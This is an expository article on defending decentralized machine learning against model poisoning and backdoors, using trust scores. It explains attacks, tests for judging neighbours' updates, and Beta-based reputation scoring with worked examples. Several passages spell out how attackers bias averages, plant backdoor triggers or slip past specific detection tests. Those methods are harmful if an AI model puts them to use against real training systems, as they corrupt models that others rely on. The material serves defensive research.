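# Trust scores as a defence against model poisoning in decentralized learning

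## Learning without a server, and how one peer can poison it

Decentralized learning lets many parties train a machine-learning model together without pooling their data or using a central server. Each participant, or peer (papers also say node, client, agent or worker), keeps its own data and copy of the model. It trains that copy, sends the result directly to a few other peers, called its neighbours, and averages the models it receives from them into its own. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, energy and finance among the fields adopting the method.

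In standard federated learning, a server collects everyone's updates, averages them and sends the average back. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue for removing the server because an attack on it or a crash stops everyone, its connection becomes a bottleneck as more participants join, and whoever runs it can alter every participant's model. But the server is also the only place where all the updates can be compared. Without it, each peer sees only what its neighbours send and has to decide alone what to let into its model.

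### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, each with three parts, which Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, call local training, communication and aggregation. Write $\theta_i^{t}$ for the model that peer $i$ holds at the start of round $t$. It is a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. Peer $i$ first runs some steps of gradient descent on its own data, which nudge the parameters in the direction that reduces its errors, and arrives at an intermediate model $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$. It sends this to all its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it averages:

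$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} w_{ij}\,\theta_j^{t+1/2}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to the model from $j$. The weights are never negative, add up to 1, and are the same for every parameter.

With equal weights, a peer with three neighbours gives each of the four models, its own included, a weight of 1/4. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) uses another common choice, Metropolis weights. These set $w_{ij}$ to $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d$ is a peer's number of neighbours, and give the remaining weight to the peer's own model. A peer with three neighbours and a peer with nine would give each other 1/10. Both kinds of weights depend only on the shape of the network, not on what a neighbour sends.

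With repeated averaging, what a peer sends in one round reaches its neighbours' neighbours in the next. Peers that never communicate directly therefore still learn from one another, but harmful updates spread the same way. Each peer finishes with its own final model, similar to the rest.

### What an attacker can do

The usual worst case is the Byzantine peer, which may behave in any way, including lying and sending different models to different neighbours. Fang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows every peer's training data, the averaging rule and how the peers are connected, but cannot change the connections. An honest peer does not know which of its neighbours are malicious, or how many. Some threat models are milder. Biswas and colleagues, for example, assume that attackers know the network and the defence, but not the honest peers' data.

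An attacker who controls a peer can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the peer's training data, for instance by swapping the labels on its images, and then lets training run normally. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a deliberately harmful model or update to the neighbours that will average it in. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom, because the update can be any list of numbers, not just one that training could produce. In either case the neighbours cannot inspect the data behind an update, so they have to judge the numbers they receive.

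Attacks differ in aim as well. An untargeted attack ruins the model's accuracy across the board, and a victim has a fair chance of noticing by testing the model on its own data. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact and changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that carry a trigger of the attacker's choosing. Gabrielli and Tolomei, working with images of handwritten digits, had each malicious peer stamp a small white square on a fifth of its images and relabel them as zeros. A model with this backdoor reads normal digits correctly and answers "zero" when the square is present. (The attacker here did it entirely through data, so the choice of method and the choice of aim are separate.)

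Biswas and colleagues put a single malicious peer among 16 that were learning to classify small photographs, with the classes in different proportions at each peer. The backdoor worked on more than 60% of triggered images on average across the honest peers' models, and on more than 80% in the models of the attacker's direct neighbours.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose peer A has the value 1.0 for one parameter after local training, and two of its three neighbours send 0.9 and 1.1. If the third neighbour is honest and sends 1.0, the average of the four values is 1.0. If it sends 100, the average is (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 100) / 4 = 25.75. An attacker who knows the other three values can choose the average exactly. For example, it can set A's value to −5 by sending −23, because (3.0 − 23) / 4 = −5.

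Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this trick works against every weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero. A smaller weight doesn't prevent it, because an attacker with a weight of 0.01 can send a number about a hundred times larger. Their proof was for learning with a server. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, made a similar point about peers, showing that one malicious peer is enough to corrupt its neighbours' averages. Raynal and colleagues turned this into an attack that computes a separate harmful update for each neighbour and so steers all of them to the same model. Blanchard and colleagues noted that a weight of zero would cancel the attack, but that setting it requires knowing which participant is malicious. Trust scores are meant to identify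 that participant.

### Malicious majorities in small neighbourhoods

A simpler defence is to ignore outliers. If A takes the median of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, it gets 1.05, and the attack has almost no effect. Researchers have devised many rules of this sort, but most work only if fewer than half, or a third, of the compared values are malicious. A server that receives values from hundreds of participants may reasonably assume this, but a peer compares only a handful, so a few malicious neighbours can form a majority. If three of A's four neighbours are malicious and send 100, A takes the median of 0.9, 1.0, 100, 100 and 100, which is 100.

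Most of an honest peer's neighbours can be malicious even when most of the network is honest. In a ring of 20 peers, each peer has two neighbours, so two malicious peers, a tenth of the network, can surround an honest one. This can also happen by chance. If 20 of 100 peers are malicious and each peer has five neighbours drawn at random, an honest peer has a little over a 5% chance that three or more of them are malicious, so on average four or five of the 80 honest peers will be in this position. With ten neighbours each, the chance of a malicious majority drops below 1%, so sparse networks are more exposed, although they take fewer resources to run.

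Outlier filters therefore need an honest majority around every honest peer. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, tested this condition on a ring of five honest peers, each also connected to two attackers. Attackers outnumbered honest peers two to one overall, but each honest peer, counting itself, still had three honest values against two. Two standard filters, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, sometimes withstood the attack. When the experimenters connected one more attacker to one peer, training failed across the whole ring every time. Their own method held up because each peer used its own update as a reference point instead of relying on a majority.

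An attacker can also choose where in the network to place malicious peers. When Gabrielli and Tolomei moved the same number of malicious peers to better-connected positions, the backdoor spread much further, even against a defence that filters updates. Honest peers that had picked up part of the backdoor passed it on to others with no malicious neighbour.

### What a filter without memory misses

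Even when most peers in the neighbourhood are honest, a filter that checks each round separately misses an attack that makes small changes over many rounds. Suppose honest updates to one parameter scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious peer always sends a value that is 1 too low. In any single round, this value doesn't stand out, because about one honest value in six is at least that low. Over 100 rounds, an honest peer's average error shrinks to roughly 0.1 while the attacker's stays at 1, but detecting the difference requires a record of which peer sent each update.

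Some aggregation rules would give the same result if the senders' names were shuffled in each round. These include the median, the trimmed mean and most other popular filters. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that a suitable attack leaves any such rule with an error of at least the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share of participants, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest updates and $\mu$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. More rounds of training do not remove this error.

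The theorem supports using some kind of memory, but it comes from the server setting. Instead of trust scores, Karimireddy and colleagues had each participant send a running average of its updates, which makes a steady bias stand out. They also assumed that the malicious participants stay the same throughout, and pointed out that no method converges if different participants can be malicious in each round. A score attached to a peer's name depends on that assumption just as much.

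A trust score takes less memory than a history of updates because it stores only the verdicts on them. If a test flags a malicious peer in six rounds out of ten and an honest one in one round out of ten, a filter that acts only on the latest verdict lets in four of every ten malicious updates for as long as training lasts. After 20 rounds, a peer that keeps count has about 12 flags against the malicious neighbour and 2 against the honest one, and can exclude the malicious one. Biswas and colleagues use memory in much this way, ejecting a neighbour after repeated rejections, partly to make up for the attacks that their test misses. Counting does not help if the test never flags the attacker, so if the small bias in the earlier example passes every time, the malicious peer earns a perfect score.

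### From ad hoc networks to model training

Scoring peers on their past conduct is older than decentralized learning. In *On Trust Models and Trust Evaluation Metrics for Ad Hoc Networks*, Theodorakopoulos and Baras (2006) studied wireless devices that relay each other's traffic without fixed infrastructure or an authority to vouch for them. They defined trust as a relation between participants based on evidence from their earlier interactions. A device could also form an opinion of a stranger from the opinions of devices in between, with second-hand opinions counting for less than direct experience.

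They recognised that a malicious device can spread false reports about good ones. In their simulations of 100 devices, the malicious ones gave each other top marks and gave their honest neighbours the worst. Good and bad devices were hard to tell apart in the early rounds but separated later. This happened even when half the network was malicious, although there was enough evidence to classify fewer devices in that case. However, the simulations assumed that an honest device's direct opinion of its neighbours moves towards the truth over time, so they tested the sharing of opinions but not how a device should form them.

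*Using Trust in Distributed Consensus with Adversaries in Sensor and Other Networks* (Liu and Baras, 2014) addresses that gap in a setting closer to machine learning. Sensors had to agree on a number by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' values, which is the averaging step above without training. Liu and Baras proposed tests for a neighbour's message, a record that gives older evidence less weight, a way to merge neighbours' opinions, and averaging weights based on the resulting scores.

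Gholami, Torkzaban and Baras (2021), in *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems*, applied this procedure to model training almost unchanged (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, networks of computers that sense and control physical things). They simulated 80 peers, a tenth of which were malicious and sent random parameters. After 120 passes of training, the error measure on held-out data was 0.14 with no attack and 0.18 with the attack and trust scores. Without the scores, training under attack did not converge. All the peers held data of the same kind, and random parameters are about the easiest poison to recognise, so the experiment shows that the procedure can work in model training but gives little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the scoring. The same three researchers later published a short conference paper on the serverless case, *Trusted Decentralized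 Federated Learning* (2022).

The procedure runs inside every round, after a peer has received its neighbours' updates and before it averages them. The peer does four things:

1. Judge. It tests each update, for instance by measuring how far it lies from the peer's own model, and gives a verdict from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). This verdict is the round's evidence about that neighbour.
2. Remember. It adds the evidence to a running record for the neighbour, in which recent rounds count for more than old ones, and computes a first-hand trust score from the record.
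3. Combine. It collects the scores that other peers have given the same neighbour and merges them into a network-wide trust score, listening more to the peers that it trusts itself.
4. Weight. It sets the weights $w_{ij}$ in the averaging formula from these scores, so that a neighbour with a poor record gets a small share of the new model or, since any non-zero weight leaves room for a large enough number, no share at all.

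## Judging a neighbour's update

Each round, a peer can judge the model it receives from a neighbour by comparing its parameters with those of the peer's own model or its other neighbours' models, or by testing it on the peer's own data. In the formulas below, $\theta_j$ is the model that peer $i$ has received from neighbour $j$ this round, and $\theta_i$ is peer $i$'s own model after local training. The distance between them, $\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|$, is the square root of the summed squared differences over all parameters.

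### Distance from the other neighbours

One test needs nothing except the models themselves. For each neighbour, Gholami and colleagues compute the average squared distance between its model and every model in the neighbourhood, peer $i$'s own included:

$$\text{dev}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l}\|\theta_l-\theta_j\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of models. Neighbour $j$ gets a 1 if its deviation is at most a chosen multiple of the median deviation, and a 0 otherwise.

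$\text{dev}_{ij}$ equals the squared distance from $\theta_j$ to the plain average of the $n$ models, plus a term that is the same for every neighbour. The test therefore needs only one pass over each model, without computing the distance between every pair.

That shared term is also a weakness, because malicious models inflate it for every neighbour. Suppose peer A has four neighbours and the models have a single parameter. If A and three neighbours hold 0 and the fourth sends 100, the honest deviations are 2,000 and the malicious one is 8,000, four times the median. If two neighbours send 100, the honest deviations are 4,000 and the malicious ones 6,000. With a multiple of 2, both malicious models pass, and they would still pass if they sent a million, because the ratio of 6 to 4 does not depend on the value they send. A smaller multiple would catch them, but a multiple of 1 rejects about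 half the neighbours in every round, even when all are honest.

### Movement towards one's own model

The other test from Gholami and colleagues ignores the rest of the neighbourhood and looks at how one neighbour has changed since the last round. Honest peers are converging on similar models, so an honest neighbour should be getting closer. Neighbour $j$ gets a 1 if

$$\|\theta_i^{\text{old}}-\theta_j\| \;\le\; \|\theta_i^{\text{old}}-\theta_j^{\text{old}}\|$$

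where "old" marks the models from the previous round. Peer $i$ has to keep its own previous model and one number per neighbour, last round's distance. It has no threshold to tune, and malicious neighbours cannot outvote anyone.

The reasoning holds only while the peers are still far apart. If two honest peers had identical models last round, any training now moves each away from the other's old model. Even without perfect agreement, once training settles down, an honest neighbour's small movements are as likely to lead away from peer $i$'s old model as towards it, so about half of its verdicts will be 0. False alarms are therefore most common when training is going well. Meanwhile, a malicious neighbour can start far away, move slightly closer each round, and receive a 1 every time.

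### Distance from one's own model

BALANCE, the defence that Fang and colleagues proposed, uses the peer's own current model as the reference point. Peer $i$ accepts $\theta_j$ if

$$\|\theta_i-\theta_j\| \;\le\; \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

Here $t$ is the current round, $T$ is the total number of rounds, $\gamma$ sets the initial limit and $\kappa$ sets how quickly it tightens. The limit tightens because honest models become more similar as training converges. With the default values $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the allowed distance falls from 30% to 11% of the length of the peer's own model. In the first round, an accepted model is between 0.7 and 1.3 times as long as the peer's own and points within about 17 degrees of it. By the last round, the angle is about 6 degrees.

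The test takes one distance calculation per neighbour and requires no data or honest majority. If $\gamma$ is too large, the test accepts malicious models. If $\kappa$ is too large, the limit shrinks faster than the honest models converge, and the peer starts rejecting honest neighbours' models. Fang and colleagues also tried accepting only neighbours at or below the median distance, but this rejected many honest models. Not shrinking the limit over time did little harm. Some malicious models were accepted late, when they could do less damage.

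The limit depends on the length of the whole model, but one round of training may move the model by only a small fraction of that length. If a model has length 10 and one round moves it by 0.2, the initial limit of 3 equals fifteen rounds of movement, which leaves an attacker some room to send a harmful update within the limit.

In large models, Euclidean distance can also miss an attack because it combines the differences across every parameter, so many tiny honest differences can hide a few large malicious ones. If two honest models with a million parameters differ by 0.01 in each, their distance is 10. If an attacker then shifts a hundred of those parameters by about 0.5 more, the distance rises only to about 11.2.

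Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, responded to this by also estimating how much the neighbours' training data differ. For each neighbour, the peer searches for made-up inputs that would have produced the same change in the model, and then measures how far apart these datasets are. It adds this to the distance between models and uses the total to sort its neighbours into two groups. It keeps the group whose models point more nearly in the same direction as its own, even if that group is smaller. The peer has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every neighbour in every round, and each neighbour has to disclose how long it trained and its batch size.

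### Performance on one's own data

A peer has something that the server in standard federated learning usually lacks, which is data to test a model on. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Sentinel*, built a three-step defence around it:

1. Compare directions. The peer computes the cosine similarity between its own model and the neighbour's, layer by layer, and takes the average. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites. The peer discards any model that falls below a threshold, which also saves it the cost of testing that model further.
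2. Measure the loss. The peer runs each remaining model on at least 300 examples that it has held out from training. It compares the neighbour's average loss so far, $\bar\ell_j$, with its own, $\bar\ell_i$, and computes a weight.
3. Cap the size. In every layer where the neighbour's parameters are longer than its own, the peer scales them down to its own length. It never scales anything up. (The paper's pseudocode has this ratio upside down, which would leave oversized layers alone and shrink small ones. The text describes the correct version.)

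The weight in step 2 is

$$w_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\bar\ell_j-\bar\ell_i,\,0)}{\bar\ell_i}\right)$$

A neighbour whose model does at least as well as peer $i$'s own on peer $i$'s data gets a weight of 1. One with twice the loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the loss gets 0.14. Peer $i$ sets weights below a cut-off to zero. The weight depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the same difference in loss lowers a neighbour's weight more as peer $i$'s own model improves.

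Testing on data takes more computation than measuring distances, though not much more in a small network. In the experiments that Feng and colleagues ran on handwritten digits, each of ten peers trained for three passes over 6,000 images per round, then tested its own model and those of up to nine neighbours on 300 images. That is up to 3,000 test runs against 18,000 training steps. Since a test run takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step, the overhead is about 5%. It grows with the number of neighbours. Holding out fewer examples reduces it but makes the accuracy estimates noisier. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the peer can't reliably tell it from a model that is right 76% of the time.

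UBAR, the filter of Guo, Zhang and colleagues, applies a stricter rule than Sentinel. A peer first keeps a fixed share of its neighbours, those whose models are closest to its own, and then keeps only those with a lower loss than its own. A neighbour that does slightly worse than the peer is therefore excluded, whereas Sentinel would only slightly reduce its weight.

Loss alone leaves a question open. A neighbour's model may do badly on a peer's data because it never saw anything similar, or because the examples are hard for any model. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT*, try to separate the two with a method called MURMURA. Every peer trains a model whose output layer gives an amount of support $e_k \ge 0$ to each of the $K$ possible answers, instead of probabilities alone. (Their word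 for this is evidence, which has a different meaning here.) The model's uncertainty about an example is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k}(e_k+1)}$$

This is 1 when the model has no support for any answer and approaches 0 as support builds up. For an example that resembles the training data but is ambiguous, a well-trained model should produce plenty of support, divided among several answers. For something it has never seen, it should produce little. The peer runs the neighbour's model on up to 100 held-out examples, takes the average uncertainty $\bar u$ and the accuracy $a$, and computes

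$$s_j = (1-\bar u)\,\bigl(w_a\,a + 1 - w_a\bigr)$$

with $w_a = 0.5$ by default. If $\bar u$ exceeds 0.7, the peer also multiplies the score by $e^{-(\bar u-0.7)}$. It drops neighbours whose score is below a threshold that rises, with the default settings, from 0.15 at the start of training to about 0.24 at the end.

A neighbour with uncertainty 0.1 and accuracy 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One with uncertainty 0.8 and accuracy 0.2 scores 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, and is excluded. But a model that is wrong about every example, with uncertainty 0.05, scores 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, and passes comfortably. This happens because, with $w_a = 0.5$, low accuracy can at most halve the score. Rangwala and colleagues designed the formula to find compatible neighbours among honest ones, and their experiments contained no attackers. Anyone using it as a defence would need to give accuracy much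 more weight.

### Agreement with one's own gradient

Instead of running every neighbour's model, a peer can work out once which direction would improve its own model and check whether each neighbour moved that way. *TrustGraph-DFL* (2026) does this with the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on peer $i$'s held-out data, calculated at the start of the round. If $\Delta_j$ is the change that neighbour $j$ made to its model in local training, the score is

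$$s_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\Delta_j,\,-g_i)\bigr)$$

The minus sign is needed because a gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, and training moves the opposite way. The paper's formula omits it and, if applied as written, would give honest neighbours a score of zero and reward malicious ones.

Each round, the test adds one gradient for the peer and one dot product per neighbour, so with many neighbours it takes much less computation than Sentinel's test. However, cosine similarity ignores size, so an update that points in the right direction but is a hundred times too long still scores 1. The peer therefore needs to cap the update's size, as Sentinel does in its third step. Also, peer $i$ never sees the model from which neighbour $j$ started the round, so it has to trust the $\Delta_j$ that the neighbour reports. It is safer to test $\theta_j$ minus peer $i$'s own starting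 model, since $\theta_j$ is what will enter the average.

### The same update under five tests

A small example shows how much the choice of test matters. The models have two parameters, and last round every peer held (2, 4). After local training, peer A holds (3, 4). Its neighbours B, C and D send (3, 5), (5, 4) and (3, 4). On A's held-out data, the loss of a model $(x, y)$ is $0.1 + 0.02(x-5)^2 + (y-4)^2$, so A's best possible model is (5, 4), and an error in the second parameter raises the loss far more than an equal error in the first.

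The distance test uses a multiple of 1.5, BALANCE is in its first round with the default settings, and the loss test is Sentinel's second step.

| Test | B: (3, 5) | C: (5, 4) | D: (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the other neighbours (limit 2.6) | 1.75, pass | 3.25, fail | 1.25, pass |
| Movement towards A's old model (distance before and after) | 0 to 1.4, fail | 0 to 3, fail | 0 to 1, fail |
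| BALANCE (limit 1.5) | 1, pass | 2, fail | 0, pass |
| Loss on A's data (A's own: 0.18) | 1.18, weight 0.004, fail | 0.10, weight 1, pass | 0.18, weight 1, pass |
| Agreement with A's gradient | 0.71, pass | 1, pass | 1, pass |

C sent the best possible model for A, but both distance tests reject it because it is ahead of everyone else's. B's model would raise A's loss more than sixfold, yet both distance tests and the gradient test accept it. The gradient test misses the damage because the second parameter already had its best value for A at the starting point, so the gradient in that direction was zero. D sent a model identical to A's, which fails the movement test.

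These numbers do not show whether B is malicious. B may be an attacker who knows which parameter matters to A, or an honest peer whose own data favour a value of 5.

### Why honest peers look suspicious

B's case is common because peers rarely hold the same mix of data, and local training fits each model to its own peer's data. If a peer's images show only the digits 0, 1 and 2, its model learns never to predict 3, because every training step raises the outputs for the digits it sees relative to the others. Its parameters end up far from those of a peer that holds 3, 4 and 5. In the first round it also gets none of that peer's images right, while random guessing would get one in ten. It therefore fails both the distance check and the data check, and an attacker trying to make the network forget the digit 3 would send a similar model.

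The harm from these false alarms is easiest to see in experiments without attackers, where every rejected neighbour is honest. Fang and colleagues gave each of 20 peers images of only three digits and recorded the error of the worst-off peer, which was 10% with plain averaging, 42% with UBAR and 56% with the median. When 80% of each peer's images were of one digit and the rest covered all the others, the error was 14% for both UBAR and the median. Feng and colleagues saw a similar loss for Sentinel on a set of small colour photographs. With moderately uneven data and no attack, it scored 0.45 on a 0-to-1 accuracy measure, compared with 0.60 for plain averaging.

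The evidence on BALANCE is mixed. In the three-digit experiment, which had no attackers, its worst-peer error was 10%, the same as plain averaging. But when Rangwala and colleagues tested it without attackers on smartphone motion data, it reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for plain averaging. Fang and colleagues found no such gap on recordings from the same dataset. Two differences probably explain this. Fang and colleagues gave each peer one phone user's data, while Rangwala and colleagues divided the data so that most peers had only one or two of the six activities. Rangwala and colleagues' peers also trained for five passes over the data between exchanges, for 30 rounds in all, compared with 1,000 rounds in Fang and colleagues' experiment. Models that train longer alone drift further apart, and BALANCE's limit doesn't account for this. On the other two datasets that Rangwala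 and colleagues used, BALANCE beat plain averaging when the data were very uneven, so rejecting dissimilar peers sometimes helps.

In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) measured how often screening rejected honest updates and accepted malicious ones. A coordinator tested every update from 50 participants on a shared set of 1,000 images. A fifth of the participants had trained on images with swapped labels. With moderately uneven data, the coordinator accepted 90.3% of honest updates and 4.2% of malicious ones. With very uneven data, it accepted 76.9% of honest updates and 11.5% of malicious ones. Both kinds of error became more frequent, so a stricter or looser threshold could not have fixed both.

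Those figures come from a test designed to be lenient. Shrestha and Joshi argue that it is a mistake to require each update to improve accuracy, because an honest update can lower accuracy by itself and still be useful once averaged with others. They compare the updates with one another instead. If $g_j$ is the change in accuracy that update $j$ causes, $m$ is the median change in the round, and $s$ is 1.48 times the median distance from $m$, the coordinator rejects an update when

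$$\frac{g_j-m}{s} < -3.5$$

Suppose five updates change accuracy by −1, −2, −2, −3 and −20 percentage points. A rule that accepted only improvements would reject all five. With $m$ = −2 and $s$ about 1.5, the fourth update scores about −0.7 and is accepted, while the last scores about −12 and is rejected. Shrestha and Joshi also reject updates whose direction or size is far from the norm. A single peer could apply the same formula to its neighbours, but with only three or four of them the median is unreliable, and malicious neighbours can be the majority. The rule would also exclude the last update if it came from the only peer that holds a rare class.

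*TrustGraph-DFL* reports a lower rate of false alarms. About 9% of honest neighbours got a weight of zero even when half the network was malicious, compared with 35% for an older distance-based filter. I would be wary of the 9% figure, because the same experiments report around 90% accuracy on small colour photographs for a simple neural network trained on 10,000 images, far higher than such models normally reach.

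### From honesty to usefulness

A distance test measures how unusual an update is, and a test on held-out data measures whether the update would help the peer that runs the test. Neither directly measures honesty, and the held-out test can give an honest update a low score or a malicious one a high score.

Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* that a peer trained on very different data can damage another's model even if it is honest and well trained. Whether it is a mistake to reject such a peer depends on the goal. Rangwala and colleagues want each wearable device to recognise its own user's activities, so a device loses little by ignoring people who move differently. But if the goal is one model that works for everybody, it has to learn from those people too. A hospital that has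 never seen a certain disease has no held-out cases of it, so its test can't detect that a neighbour's update would help it recognise the disease. Strict selection can also leave peers training almost in isolation, as happened when MURMURA found few compatible neighbours on heart-rate data that varied greatly between people.

A malicious update can also be useful. A backdoored model passes the loss test because the peer's held-out examples don't contain the trigger. Against untargeted attacks, usefulness is the better criterion, because a model that lowers a peer's loss on representative data has not ruined its accuracy, whoever sent it.

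The same distinction applies to the scores that peers build from these judgements. When A judges B poorly using A's data, the judgement partly reflects A's data, so a third peer whose data resemble B's would be wrong to take it as a warning.

### Choosing a test

Sentinel and UBAR both compare parameters before running the test on data, which takes more computation. This order suits most networks in which peers can spare some data. The movement test is too prone to false alarms to use alone. The table lists the main cases.

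| Situation | Suitable test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Similar data, mostly honest neighbours, no data to spare | Distance from the other neighbours | Two or more colluding neighbours in a small neighbourhood |
| Similar data, possibly a malicious majority | Distance from one's own model, with a tightening limit | Long local training, which drives honest models apart |
| Uneven data, each peer wants a model for its own use | Loss on held-out data, or MURMURA's score with more weight on accuracy | Backdoors, and too few held-out examples |
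| Many neighbours, little computing power, some held-out data | Agreement with one's own gradient, plus a cap on size | Updates that overshoot, or that harm parameters where the gradient is near zero |
| Uneven data, one model for everybody | Change in accuracy relative to other updates, on data that cover every class | Honest peers with rare classes, and neighbourhoods too small for a stable median |
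| Early rounds, models still far apart | Movement towards one's own model, as a supplement | False alarms once the models agree |

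## Keeping a score that remembers past behaviour

Every test of a neighbour's update is sometimes wrong, so a single result is weak grounds for trusting or excluding that neighbour. A first-hand trust score combines all of a peer's test results for a neighbour into one number. The peer must decide how long each result counts and whether a failed test should count more than a passed one.

### The Beta score

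Gholami and colleagues and Liu and Baras both use a formula that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, devised for rating buyers and sellers in online trade. Suppose neighbour $j$ passes peer $i$'s test with a fixed but unknown probability $x$ in every round. Before any evidence arrives, peer $i$ treats all values of $x$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $r$ good verdicts and $s$ bad ones, the plausibility of each value is proportional to $x^r(1-x)^s$. This curve, scaled to have an area of 1, is the Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. First-hand trust $\tau_{ij}$ is its mean:

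$$\tau_{ij}=\frac{\int_0^1 x\cdot x^{r}(1-x)^{s}\,dx}{\int_0^1 x^{r}(1-x)^{s}\,dx}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The last step follows from $\int_0^1 x^a(1-x)^b\,dx = a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$.

The formula adds one imaginary good verdict and one imaginary bad one to the record, then takes the share of good verdicts. A neighbour with no record therefore scores 0.5, and one good verdict raises that to 0.67 rather than 1. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.8, a little below the raw share of 0.875. With a hundred times as many outcomes in the same proportion, the two would be almost identical.

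A verdict $I$ can also be a fraction between 0 and 1, which adds $I$ to $r$ and $1-I$ to $s$. For example, a doubtful update that gets 0.5 adds half a point to each.

### Letting old evidence fade

When every outcome counts equally, bad behaviour only slowly lowers the score of a neighbour with a long good record. Jøsang and Ismail considered someone who behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times, which gives a final score of 26/52, or 0.5. To give recent behaviour more weight, they multiply the counts of good and bad outcomes by a forgetting factor below 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.8, the same history ends at 0.15. A node stores only these two counts for each neighbour, not a list of past verdicts.

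Forgetting also limits how high the score can go. With a factor of $\rho$, $r$ can't rise above $1/(1-\rho)$ even if every verdict is good, because at that value each round's fading cancels the new verdict. A factor of 0.8 caps $r$ at 5 and the score at 6/7, or 0.857, while a factor of 0.95 caps them at 20 and 0.955. A smaller factor makes the score react faster but narrows the gap between the scores of a good neighbour and a stranger.

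Jøsang and Ismail used one factor for both counts. Gholami and colleagues use two:

$$r \leftarrow \rho_1 r + I, \qquad s \leftarrow \rho_2 s + (1-I), \qquad \rho_1 < \rho_2$$

Liu and Baras explain that the larger factor in their model keeps bad behaviour on the record for longer. This is useful because a malicious peer can earn good verdicts whenever it likes by sending honest updates, so good verdicts are weak evidence of honesty. An honest peer gets a bad verdict only when the test makes a mistake, so bad verdicts are much stronger evidence of malice if mistakes are rare. The argument is much weaker when mistakes are common, as they are when peers hold uneven data.

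Bad evidence still has to fade, because with $\rho_2 = 1$, $s$ would never shrink, while $r$ would stay at 5 or below. An honest neighbour wrongly judged bad in 2% of rounds would have a trust score of about 0.35 after 500 rounds, and the score would keep falling.

### Three bad rounds and the way back

Neither paper gives values for the two factors. The examples here use 0.8 for good evidence and 0.95 for bad, so good evidence loses half its weight in about three rounds and bad evidence in about thirteen.

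A neighbour that has behaved well for a long time has $r = 5$ and $s = 0$, and scores 0.857. Three bad verdicts in a row have this effect:

- After one, $r = 0.8 \times 5 = 4$ and $s = 1$, so the score is 5/7 = 0.714.
- After two, $r = 3.2$ and $s = 0.95 + 1 = 1.95$, so the score is 4.2/7.15 = 0.587.
- After three, $r = 2.56$ and $s = 2.85$, so the score is 3.56/7.41 = 0.480.

The neighbour now scores less than a stranger. If all its later verdicts are good, it recovers as follows.

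| Bad rounds in a row | Straight after | 5 good rounds later | 10 later | 20 later | 50 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.848 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.839 |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.619 | 0.679 | 0.747 | 0.831 |

Three bad rounds lower the score by 0.377. It takes nine good rounds to recover half of that and 34 to get back to 0.8. The good count recovers within about ten rounds, and after that the score can rise only as fast as the bad count fades.

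Nearly all of the extra severity comes during the recovery. If both factors were 0.8, three bad rounds would still bring the score down to 0.509, not much above 0.480. But ten good rounds later it would be back at 0.820, compared with 0.679 here. A larger factor for bad evidence therefore does little to catch an attacker sooner. It mainly slows the recovery of trust, both for attackers and for honest peers that the test has misjudged.

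### Where the score settles

Many neighbours, honest ones included, get a bad verdict every so often. If a neighbour gets one in a share $p$ of rounds, then on average $r$ gains $1-p$ per round and loses a fifth of its value, so it settles around $5(1-p)$. In the same way, $s$ gains $p$ and loses a twentieth, so it settles around $20p$. The long-run score is then approximately

$$\tau \approx \frac{5(1-p)+1}{5(1-p)+20p+2} = \frac{6-5p}{7+15p}$$

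| Share of bad rounds | 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run score | 0.857 | 0.742 | 0.647 | 0.500 | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.045 |

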